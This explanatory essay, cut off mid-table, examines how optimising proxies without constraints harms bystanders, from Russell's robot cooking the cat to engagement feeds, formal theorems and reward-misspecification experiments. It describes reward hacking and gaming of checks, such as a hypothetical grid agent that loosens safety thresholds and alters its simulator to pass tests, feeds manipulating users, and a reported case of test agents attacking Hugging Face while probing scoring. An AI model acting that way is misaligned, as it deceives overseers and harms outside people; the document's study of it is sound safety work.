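# How optimising a proxy without constraints harms bystanders, in engagement ranking and in robots

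## What a proxy, a constraint and a bystander are

Many computer systems make decisions by optimisation. Their designers choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, and the system searches for the action that makes this quantity as large or as small as possible. Route planners and many robots work this way, as do social media feeds that use engagement ranking, which orders posts by the clicks, replies, shares or viewing time that a model predicts they will produce. Optimisation does harm when the best-scoring action hurts somebody whom the quantity leaves out.

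Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains the problem with two examples. One is a household robot that is minding the children. In the version in the NZ Herald's *How can we ensure that computers do what we want*, a parent who is running late asks the robot to make a meal. Nobody has told the robot that the cat matters, so when it finds the fridge empty, it works out the cat's nutritional value and cooks it. Russell told the same story to students and blamed the missing balance between nutritional and sentimental value, according to Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*.

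The other example is a feed designed only to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by learning what people want to read. It can also do so by changing people so that they become more predictable, a method Russell lists in his lecture slides.

A system's objective is the quantity that its designers build or train it to maximise or minimise. Other fields have other names for this quantity. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise utility. The robot's objective is the food value of dinner. The feed's objective is the number of clicks, which is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers put in the objective in place of what they want. Presumably they want readers to find the feed worth reading, which no sensor records.

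A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. The feed's policy determines which posts a user gets at a given moment, and in what order. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, people write the objective and the training process finds the policy. So a robot could learn to cook the cat when the fridge is empty without any programmer writing that instruction, as a by-product of the search for a policy that produces a good dinner.

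Designers can protect the cat in two ways. S(a) is the score of an action a, and h(a) is the harm that action does to something the designers care about.

- With a constraint, the system maximises S(a) among those actions for which h(a) stays below a fixed limit. An action over the limit is out, however much it would raise the score.
- With a penalty, the system maximises S(a) − λh(a), where λ is the price of a unit of harm. A large enough gain can outweigh the price.

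An example with invented scores shows how a penalty differs from a constraint. Suppose cat stew scores 10 and beans borrowed from next door score 6. A penalty of 3 for cooking the cat lowers the stew's score to 7, so the robot still cooks it. A penalty of 5 lowers it to 5, so the family eats beans. But if the neighbours are away the following week and the best alternative is dry crackers, which score 2, the robot cooks the stew even with the penalty of 5. A constraint rules out the stew in both weeks, though it leaves the children with only crackers in the second.

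A bystander is someone the system affects but whose welfare is not part of its objective. This is broader than the ordinary meaning because it can include the people the system serves. The children in Russell's story are bystanders even though the robot works for them, because its objective covers feeding them but not how they feel when they learn what they ate. A feed's user is also a bystander if the feed's objective is only clicks.

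### Measuring badly and leaving things out

An objective can go wrong because it measures the wanted thing badly, or because it omits other things that matter. People often confuse these two errors.

Suppose a school pays its teachers by their pupils' exam marks. The teachers drill past papers for weeks, and marks go up, but the pupils know little more history than before. The objective did include the learning the school wanted, but only through a poor proxy, exam marks.

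A courier firm that pays its drivers for each parcel delivered on time has a good proxy but lacks a constraint to protect pedestrians. Punctual delivery is exactly what the firm and its customers want, and the scanner at the door records it accurately. But a driver can deliver more parcels on time by speeding down residential streets, which endangers pedestrians.

A town that pays a bounty for every dead rat makes both errors. The number of dead rats is a poor proxy for how few live ones remain, so some residents start breeding rats to collect the bounty. The bounty also has no constraint on method, so others put down poison where children play.

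We can tell whether a problem comes from a bad proxy or a missing constraint by asking whether it would remain if the designers could perfectly measure what they asked for. If the town could count its living rats, people would no longer profit from breeding them, but the poison would still be where it was.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, make nearly the same distinction using an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If the robot is rewarded for finding no messes, it might disable its own vision. They call this reward hacking, and it exploits a poor proxy. The robot might also get the floor clean but knock over a vase because that lets it work faster, which they call a negative side effect.

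Poor proxies and missing constraints are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A platform could replace clicks with a perfect measure of how glad each user was to have seen a post. That would fix the poor proxy, but it wouldn't help a shopkeeper who has never opened the app and is the subject of a false rumour that users are glad to read. In principle, every missing constraint is also a bad proxy if designers want everything to go well, since an objective that omits the vase is then a poor measure of what they want. Russell's own argument, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) reports it, covers both errors: nobody can include all the goals and exceptions in a reward function and also weight them correctly.

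### Side effects and instrumental harms

The shopkeeper's loss is a side effect, a harm that comes with the chosen action but does not raise the score. The feed ranks the rumour highly because people click on it, and the customers he loses add no clicks. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its roller, some lumps of tar and an oil slick in the traffic, even though leaving them there does not help fill the hole.

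An instrumental harm helps to raise the score, either by removing an obstacle or by using the person harmed as a means. Russell's cat is an example, because the robot can't serve the cat for dinner without killing the family's pet. Another is a delivery robot that shoves a slow pedestrian aside, because the shove saves it time. The equivalent in a feed is modifying the user. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from a passage in Russell's book *Human Compatible* in which the algorithm learns to change its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its own reward. This harm is instrumental because changing the user's mind produces more clicks.

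Experiments are needed to find out whether real feeds do this, but the question is hard to settle. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that when a recommender learns from people it has already influenced, there is no uninfluenced population to compare them with, so nobody can tell how far it measures tastes and how far it manipulates them.

The two kinds of harm also differ in how easily designers can prevent them. If a side effect is easy to avoid, a small penalty may be enough. For example, the construction robot would spend a few more minutes and take its oil away. To prevent an instrumental harm, the penalty has to outweigh everything the system gains from the harm.

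Neither kind requires malice or any understanding of harm. Russell stresses that people themselves put the dangerous objectives into the machine, and that nobody needs to suppose an emergent consciousness with its own aims. In a passage from his book that Murray reproduces in *Algorithms That Change Us*, he writes that the algorithms that select content for feeds "aren't particularly intelligent", yet they influence billions of people. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, describes an even simpler machine, a robot vacuum cleaner that runs into a kitten's mess on the carpet and smears it all over the living room. The vacuum cleaner just executes a procedure and does not search for anything, so it will never use the kitten as an ingredient.

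Understanding the harm would not be enough to prevent it, either. A robot that could predict the children's distress exactly would still cook the cat if neither its objective nor its constraints took that distress into account.

### From Wiener's warning to the vase

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised this worry in a lecture in December 1959, before any of these machines existed. The journal *Science* printed the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener concluded from such machines that designers may no longer follow how their machines reach a decision, and that the machines may work so fast that people learn what is going wrong only when it is too late to switch them off.

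His warning therefore applies to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they are running. Anyone using such a machine, he warned, had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's examples are mostly of poor proxies that harm the people who gave the order. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. A machine that has learned war from a war game may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points, if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants. A bystander in the sense used here appears only in "The Monkey's Paw", a story he borrows from W. W. Jacobs. A man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets exactly that amount, as a consolation payment from the company whose machinery has just killed his son. The measurement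 in this case is accurate, and the harm comes from how the wish is fulfilled, since the son's death is what produces the money.

Weld and Etzioni, at the University of Washington, treated the worry as an engineering problem. Their model was Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being and takes priority over its duty to obey orders. Their main example was a "softbot", a software robot, that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

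One proposal is to give a planner conditions called "dont-disturb". The user writes down a statement, such as that a file either has a copy on tape or still exists. A plan satisfies the condition if every instance of the statement that was true at the start remains true after each step. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks whether any effect of that action would break a condition. Deleting a document that has no backup would break the condition in this example. The planner can then copy the document to tape first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. If no other way exists, it should refuse the order.

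A weaker type of condition, "restore", covers tidiness, such as compressing a file again after use. The planner has to meet it only at the end, and the user's goal takes priority if the two conflict, whereas "dont-disturb" takes priority over that goal.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged assuming that their planner has complete and correct information, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that nothing else in its world causes change. Somebody must also think of each condition and write it down. The planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal and meets the conditions, without maximising anything. Leaving out a constraint can therefore do damage even without maximising, because the planner may happen to choose a destructive plan. Maximising adds a reason to choose the destructive plan whenever it scores even slightly better.

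Two decades later, Russell (2014) stated the general claim in *Of myths and moonshine*, a reply to Lanier's essay on Edge.org. If n variables describe an outcome and the objective depends on only k of them, a system that optimises the objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. For example, if a self-driving car's objective is to reach the airport as early as possible, it omits the passenger's comfort and the distance the car keeps from cyclists, and the fastest trip reduces both. This happens often rather than always, because a variable that doesn't affect arrival time, such as the volume of the radio, may stay where it is. Proving that omitted quantities get sacrificed therefore requires assumptions about how they trade off against the quantities in the objective.

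Lanier himself located the danger in the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world. He argued that a small killer drone is the same threat whether teenagers or an algorithm send it out, so society should control the drones. This argument is somewhat persuasive for weapons, but it is less useful for a feed, whose only actuator is a screen.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine learning researchers a version of the idea they could build and test. A robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, Amodei and colleagues expect the robot to knock the vase over, and they think it might cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage in the task. The designer can add a penalty by subtracting reward when the robot breaks the vase. But the robot could also short electrical sockets or damage walls, and it may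 not be feasible to list every such harm in advance. Amodei and colleagues think the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

Nobody knows how to write down common sense. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which turned the problem into small test environments for learning agents, lists bumping into humans alongside breaking the vase and scratching the furniture. People leave all of these unsaid when they ask for a box to be moved. A robot also can't always do the job without some damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) classifies side effects by severity and by whether they are avoidable, and gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. If the only route crosses the rug, a strict constraint against dirtying it would prevent the robot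 from moving the box.

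## Why a quantity left out of the objective gets sacrificed

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model of when an incomplete objective does harm, and supplies the assumptions required for Russell's claim about omitted quantities.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Utility, which measures how good a state is for people, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The robot maximises a proxy that rises in the same way but depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

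Every state requires resources, and raising any attribute requires more. The robot has a fixed amount, so once it has used all of it, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot starts from the world as it is and changes it gradually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it eventually gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score available, but they assume nothing about how it searches.

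Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. To prove it, suppose the final state s* left an omitted attribute k above its minimum. The robot could then lower k by a small amount ε. This would not change the proxy score, which does not depend on k, but it would free resources, because raising any attribute uses them. The robot could use those resources to raise some attribute j in the proxy by a small amount δ. The new state would stay within the resource limit and score higher than s*, so s* cannot be the final state.

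This proof does not depend on how much people value k, so the robot would cut an attribute that people prize as readily as one they barely notice.

### A feed that counts two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a social media feed with four attributes: ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The budget, A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100, stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers set the feed to maximise A + B.

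The table applies these formulas to an invented starting point, with zero as the minimum for every attribute. It shows the feed raising the proxy as steeply as the budget allows.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Peak of utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
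| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy first raises utility from 16 to 20, the highest value the budget permits, and anyone judging the feed during this rise would rightly call it a success. Utility then falls to 14.1, below where it started. The proxy score rises throughout, so designers who watch only that score get no warning when utility peaks. The trade-off is worst in the last stretch, where utility falls by 1.9 while the proxy score rises by about 1%.

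The turn happens because the budget squares each attribute, so adding to an attribute uses more of the budget the more of it there already is. At the start, a small cut in diversity allows ad revenue to rise by seven times the size of the cut. At the peak, the gain equals the cut. Near the end, the gain is only a seventh of the cut, but the feed still makes the cut because its score doesn't include the lost diversity.

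Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility that an attribute adds per unit of resources its "sensitivity". In their run of the example, the feed eventually does harm no matter which pair of attributes the designers choose. They also prove that, under further assumptions, people can avoid the loss if they keep revising the proxy as sensitivities change.

### How large the loss can get

The feed loses only 1.9 from its starting point because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or very bad. More exactly, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity.

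If this condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without doing unlimited damage.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth examines the model with a smaller example. People value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, and the budget requires that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness alone drives beauty down to its minimum of 0 and reaches a utility of about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far to gain only another 0.07 of happiness, and utility would be about −5.7. With a minimum of −100, utility would be about −95.7.

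The harm depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall, and a high enough minimum can prevent it. Neth points out that if the world starts with 2 of each attribute, for a utility of 4, the robot that ignores beauty leaves people slightly better off, even though the example satisfies the compactness condition. Neth also considers the condition too strict, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, but an incomplete proxy could still do a lot of harm before reaching it.

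Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, compares the result of maximising the proxy with doing nothing. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that maximising the proxy leads to a state worse than today's. To apply this test, people only need to rank states as better or worse, not assign each one a number.

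Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. The feed in the table does not satisfy this condition, because a feed with no diversity could still reach a utility of 17.3, above the starting value of 16, by sharing the budget equally among the other three attributes. Utility still falls to 14.1, because the feed drives both diversity and well-being to zero.

Neth measures the loss from using a proxy against two baselines. The feed optimised for the proxy scores 5.9 lower than the best possible feed and 1.9 lower than the feed users had before. A company would do better to measure all four attributes and optimise their sum if it could do so at a cost of less than 5.9.

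### When an omission does no damage

An omitted attribute can end at its minimum without harming anyone, as when a charity spends its whole budget on vaccines and nothing on office furniture. In another of Neth's examples, the budget requires that x + y is at most 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. The robot puts the whole budget into y, which is also best for people, because a unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and adds twice as much utility.

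The model also assumes that cutting an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy, which isn't always true. Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). Theorem 1 concerns attributes that compete like substitutes. But if a feed's engineers make posts load faster, people click more and spend less time waiting, so users benefit even though the objective omits their time.

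But the benefit may not last. Once posts load instantly, the engineers need another way to get clicks, such as keeping people scrolling for longer. Neth argues more generally that a correlation between a proxy and something people value can disappear once a system optimises hard for the proxy.

A quantity left out of the objective becomes likely to take an extreme value when the proxy itself has to reach an unusual value, though the omission alone does not guarantee it. A system that must make as many tonnes of bolts as possible can use every machine, supplier and power line it can get. If it only has to make 15 tonnes a day, and the factory already makes about that much, it can leave nearly everything else alone.

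A modest target works less well when output is unpredictable. Suppose the designers score the system by −(w − 15)², where w is the day's output in tonnes. Its expected score is then minus the variance of w, minus the squared gap between average output and 15. If breakdowns and late deliveries give output a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, a factory that averages 15 tonnes has an expected score of −4. The system can improve on this only by making output steadier, so it has a reason to reduce the variance as far as it can, even though it has no reason to push output to an extreme. It could install spare machines, but it could also take over the suppliers or stop people from interfering with the production line.

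*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, objects to Russell's claim on different grounds. It argues that a system is likely to push variables to extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Ignorance could well make a system more cautious. If a feed's model cannot predict whether repetitive posts will drive users away, keeping some variety is the safer way to get clicks. However, this caution protects only the things that might affect the score. If a feed gets the same clicks whether or not its users are lonely, uncertainty about their loneliness would not change what it shows them.

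### Workers paid for one of several tasks

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a production worker who makes goods and maintains a machine. If the firm pays by the piece and cannot measure wear on the machine, the worker may make more pieces and neglect maintenance. The worker's attention is the limited resource, as users' attention is in the feed.

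Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the firm can measure output well, because a strong reward for output would draw the worker's attention away from other tasks. They also find that firms can use constraints in place of rewards. For example, a firm can allow a salesperson some personal business during working hours because commission gives them a reason to sell, but an employer should restrict it more tightly for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, who has no such incentive.

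People paid a fixed wage will often do a reasonable job without a bonus for each piece. That approach is little help with a feed, because a ranking algorithm needs some objective before it can put posts in any order.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model to AI systems and get a milder result than Theorem 1. They assume a system behaves as if it maximised a mixture of its evaluation score (with weight λ) and what its designers want (with weight 1 − λ). A quality the evaluation omits then gets less effort than it should, but may still get some.

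For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose also that the evaluation covers only one of them, which it values correctly. The ideal split of effort is 50–50, but the omitted quality gets 20% of the effort when λ is 0.5 and about 1% when λ is 0.9.

Wang and Huang also argue that omissions multiply when a system can use several tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that work together, since the output of one has to be suitable input for the other. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 things to check and 100 tools bring at least 5,050. Evaluators who add checks in proportion to the number of tools will therefore cover a shrinking share. This is plausible, but the prediction about effort depends on the strong assumption that a single mixture describes how the system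 behaves.

### Why a more capable system can do more damage

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, harm comes from competition for resources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives it instead from the large number of outcomes a capable system could bring about.

A consequentialist objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that produced them. Rewarding a system for curing cancer is consequentialist, whereas rewarding it for imitating what doctors do scores its actions. Designers want consequentialist objectives because they allow a system to find a cure that no doctor knows, but the system can also use methods that no doctor would accept.

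Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing a system's results with two baselines. The higher one, the "contemporary value", is the best a policy can achieve without any information about the world or about what the designers want. They illustrate it with a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there. The lower one, the "primordial value", is the best a highly capable system can achieve by maximising an objective unrelated to what the designers want. A highly capable robot with such an objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

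A catastrophe is a result below a threshold that lies between these baselines. It means a ruined world if the threshold is near the lower baseline, but it may be only somewhat worse than having no AI system if the threshold is near the higher one.

Comparing the two robots shows why the risk in this model comes from competence. Very bad outcomes are hard to produce, so an incompetent system rarely produces one. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it took random actions, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. Now suppose it is highly capable and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the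 software still passes its tests. This puts the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An engineer could rule out this trick once someone noticed it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

The main theorem turns this into a lower limit on the information about the designers' wishes that the proxy must contain for a fully capable system to stay above the threshold. The limit is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because picking them out takes more information. The other is 1/p, where p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried. If p is small, most of the safe outcomes on the designers' list will turn out to be impossible, so the list has to include many alternatives.

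Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information needed is prohibitive. They suppose that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the result is very sensitive to these guesses. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, the term in the formula that represents the lower baseline is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the formula requires about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare for the formula to require terabytes for each outcome.

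The theorem also assumes that what the designers want is independent of what is possible, and that the system can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. The second assumption is unrealistic, since somebody who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups and letting the system generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

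Another of their theorems, Goldilocks' Law, concerns optimisation pressure, which is how widely and how well a system searches for high-scoring actions. Even a proxy with very little information can produce results above the contemporary value if the pressure is low enough, provided that some of the policies available to an uninformed designer are better than others. The feed in the table is similar, because it would have done the most good by stopping halfway.

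### How far real systems resemble the optimiser

Real systems may stop well before the omitted attributes reach their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can eventually reach any state that the budget allows, whereas a feed mostly chooses among posts that people have already written. Neth notes that Theorem 1 concerns the long run and does not predict how quickly omitted attributes fall. Outside events can also keep an attribute above its minimum. For example, a feed's designers might push diversity down while a new group of users brings it back up.

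The objective in these models also stays fixed, but companies revise theirs. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective produced by current industrial methods, but they acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective while in use, and they do not determine when it is safe.

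The theorems are better evidence of which way optimisation pushes than of how far a given system has gone. Neth cites similar curves that Gao and colleagues found in reinforcement learning experiments with a simplified reward model, so the rise and fall in the feed example is not just an artefact of its formulas. To find out whether a particular feed has passed its peak, somebody has to measure its diversity and its effect on the community, which the designers left out of the objective because they were hard to measure.

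## How optimisation arrives at actions that harm bystanders

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the state an optimiser ends up in, but not the choices that lead there. The optimiser makes each choice by comparing scores. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example has to make each delivery as quickly as possible and has three ways to get past a man walking slowly along the pavement.

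| Action | Delivery time | Effect on the man |
|---|---|---|
| Follow him to the corner | 60 seconds | None |
| Go round him over the grass | 51 seconds | None |
| Shove him aside | 50 seconds | He falls |

The robot predicts how long each action would take and picks the fastest. The comparison leaves out the man's fall, so the robot knocks him down to save one second, and would do so to save even less. If the grass were drier and the detour took 49 seconds, the robot would leave him alone, but only because the detour would be faster.

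Giving the robot more options can help the man or hurt him. If it can say "excuse me" and he steps aside, the delivery might take 45 seconds, and shoving him is no longer the best action. If it can also drive at him so fast that he jumps out of the way, the delivery might take 44 seconds, and he is in danger again. A more capable system therefore does more harm only if its best new action is harmful.

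Many systems never compare actions this explicitly, because they learn a policy by trial and error. In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues (2019) describe a common method, which they used to train self-driving cars. The computer runs the current policy many times in a simulator and records the policy's actions and rewards. It then estimates which small changes to the policy would raise the expected reward, makes them, and starts again. If the delivery robot accidentally bumps into a pedestrian in one run and finishes sooner, the update makes bumping slightly more likely. After enough updates, the robot may bump into everyone in its way.

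Trial and error can reinforce a harmful action only if the policy has happened to try it, and the policy has to be complex enough to carry it out reliably. A small or briefly trained system may therefore seem safe under an objective that would make a larger one dangerous.

### Four kinds of harm

The same robot can harm people in four ways.

- Neglect is harm that the system could prevent but does not. The robot rolls past a woman who has fallen, because calling for help would take 20 seconds.
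- The robot causes a side effect when the fastest route goes through a puddle and it soaks a child.
- It removes a person as an obstacle when it shoves the man.
- It uses a person as a means when it cannot open the door of a block of flats and rings a resident's bell at three in the morning until she comes down.

Whether a person is an obstacle or a means depends on what would have happened if they had not been there. The man on the pavement was an obstacle, because the robot would have done at least as well without him, whereas the resident was a means, since the robot would otherwise still be outside the building.

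Moral philosophers have long distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Under the principle of double effect, a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, recast this as a distinction between direct and indirect agency. An agent harms people directly if it deliberately involves them in something to serve its purpose and they are harmed partly as a result. Quinn thought direct harm was harder to justify than indirect harm because it treats the victim as "available for one's purposes".

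The shove and the doorbell are direct harms under this definition, and the puddle is an indirect one. The distinction does not cover neglect because it applies only to harm that an agent causes. A constraint that only forbids the robot to cause harm does not cover neglect either, since the woman had fallen before the robot arrived.

Quinn's definition does not require the harm itself to be useful, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. This matters for the man on the pavement, because the robot needs him out of the way but gains nothing from his broken wrist. If an agent intends only the effects strictly necessary to its plan, his injury is a side effect, and so is almost any other injury. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes how this problem makes the traditional doctrine limitlessly permissive, though he also criticises Quinn's solution.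 A delivery robot may have no intentions, but Quinn's idea is still useful for sorting harms, because we can ask whether the system's score rose because it affected this person, even if the injury itself contributed nothing.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. If so, the attack was a means to that goal rather than a side effect of pursuing it.

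### Testing for an incentive to affect somebody

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that separates side effects from instrumental harms. The designer draws a diagram of the system's decision, its score and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. An incentive to control a variable X is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the score.

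*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, illustrates this with a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, and attendance affects test results, so she has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but she has no incentive to control it because she cannot change who gets ill. She also has no incentive to control the reviews of her latest paper, because her decision does not affect them and they do not affect test results. Carey and colleagues added the requirement that the decision can affect the variable because an older definition counted anything the agent would benefit from controlling. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had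 no way to do so.

In the formal definition, U is the score under a best policy, and d is some other decision the system could have made. Let X_d be the value that X would have had under d. The system has an incentive to control X if, for every best policy, some d gives

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where E is the expected value given what the system has observed. The system's actual decision stays the same on both sides, and only its effect through X changes.

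Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a feed that chooses between political and apolitical posts. As an invented example, suppose apolitical posts leave a user's opinions unchanged and get 6 clicks, while political posts harden his opinions and get 8, so the feed shows him political posts. Suppose also that he would click only 5 times if he saw the same political posts but kept his original opinions. Because 5 differs from 8, the feed has an incentive to control his opinions. If political posts did not change his opinions, the feed would show him apolitical posts instead, because 6 clicks is more than 5.

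By contrast, the shopkeeper who loses customers to a false rumour suffers a side effect. The feed's decision affects his takings, but his takings do not affect clicks, so his loss fails the second half of the test. Everitt and colleagues deliberately did not count such side effects as incentives, even those that every best policy would cause, so finding no incentive does not show that a system is harmless.

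The answer can also depend on which variables the designer includes in the diagram. If the diagram includes the pedestrian's injury but not his position, it has no path from the injury to the delivery time, so the shove looks like a side effect. Adding his position reveals the incentive to move him. Quinn faced the same difficulty, and his solution works here too, because the variable to test is whatever the system changes about the person to raise its score.

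Everitt and colleagues use the diagram to redesign the feed. Engineers train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the feed for the clicks this model predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. In the invented example, the model would predict 5 clicks for political posts and 6 for apolitical ones, so the feed would switch to apolitical posts. The new objective removes the arrow from the user's changed opinions to the score, but not the arrow from posts to opinions, so the feed could still change opinions as a side effect. The model must predict what the user would have clicked on before earlier posts changed him. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

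*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a content recommender to question how far designers can trust such diagrams. Under one plausible interpretation, the recommender adapts its behaviour to changes in how its recommendations influence the user, so its influence looks goal-directed. The paper concludes that the test is reliable only if the rules that determine the other variables do not respond to changes elsewhere in the system. A feed could easily break this condition. For example, if engineers keep retraining the preference model on users the feed has influenced, the model's predictions come to include that influence.

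Even a correct diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show whether the feed would gain many clicks or almost none by changing somebody's mind. Some incentives are also harmless. The lecturer's incentive to control attendance, for example, may just lead her to give better lectures. Someone has to train a system and watch it to find out how it acts on its incentives.

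### The car that never merges

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine proxies in four simulated settings, trained systems to maximise each proxy, and then judged the systems by a "true reward" that stood for what the designers wanted. They also varied the optimisation pressure, mainly by changing the number of parameters in the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

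In one experiment, cars on a ramp try to join a busy highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, while a neural network controls the acceleration of the rest. The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the cars' average velocity, which sounds nearly the same.

Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway traffic then flowed freely, and the average velocity rose because there were far more cars on the highway than on the ramp. But the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

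Some invented numbers show how the average velocity can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, each with 3 kilometres to go. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 150 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, the other 18 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 120 seconds. The average velocity rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second. But if the 2 ramp cars take an hour to arrive, including the wait, the average commute rises from 150 to 468 seconds.

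Average velocity falls by the same amount when a car slows from 5 metres per second to 0 as when it slows from 25 to 20. Commute time is distance divided by speed, so it grows without limit as a car comes to a halt. The proxy is therefore least accurate for stationary cars, and the larger networks exploited this.

The nine proxies had mixed results as the networks grew.

| Setting | How the proxy differed from the true reward | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
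|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
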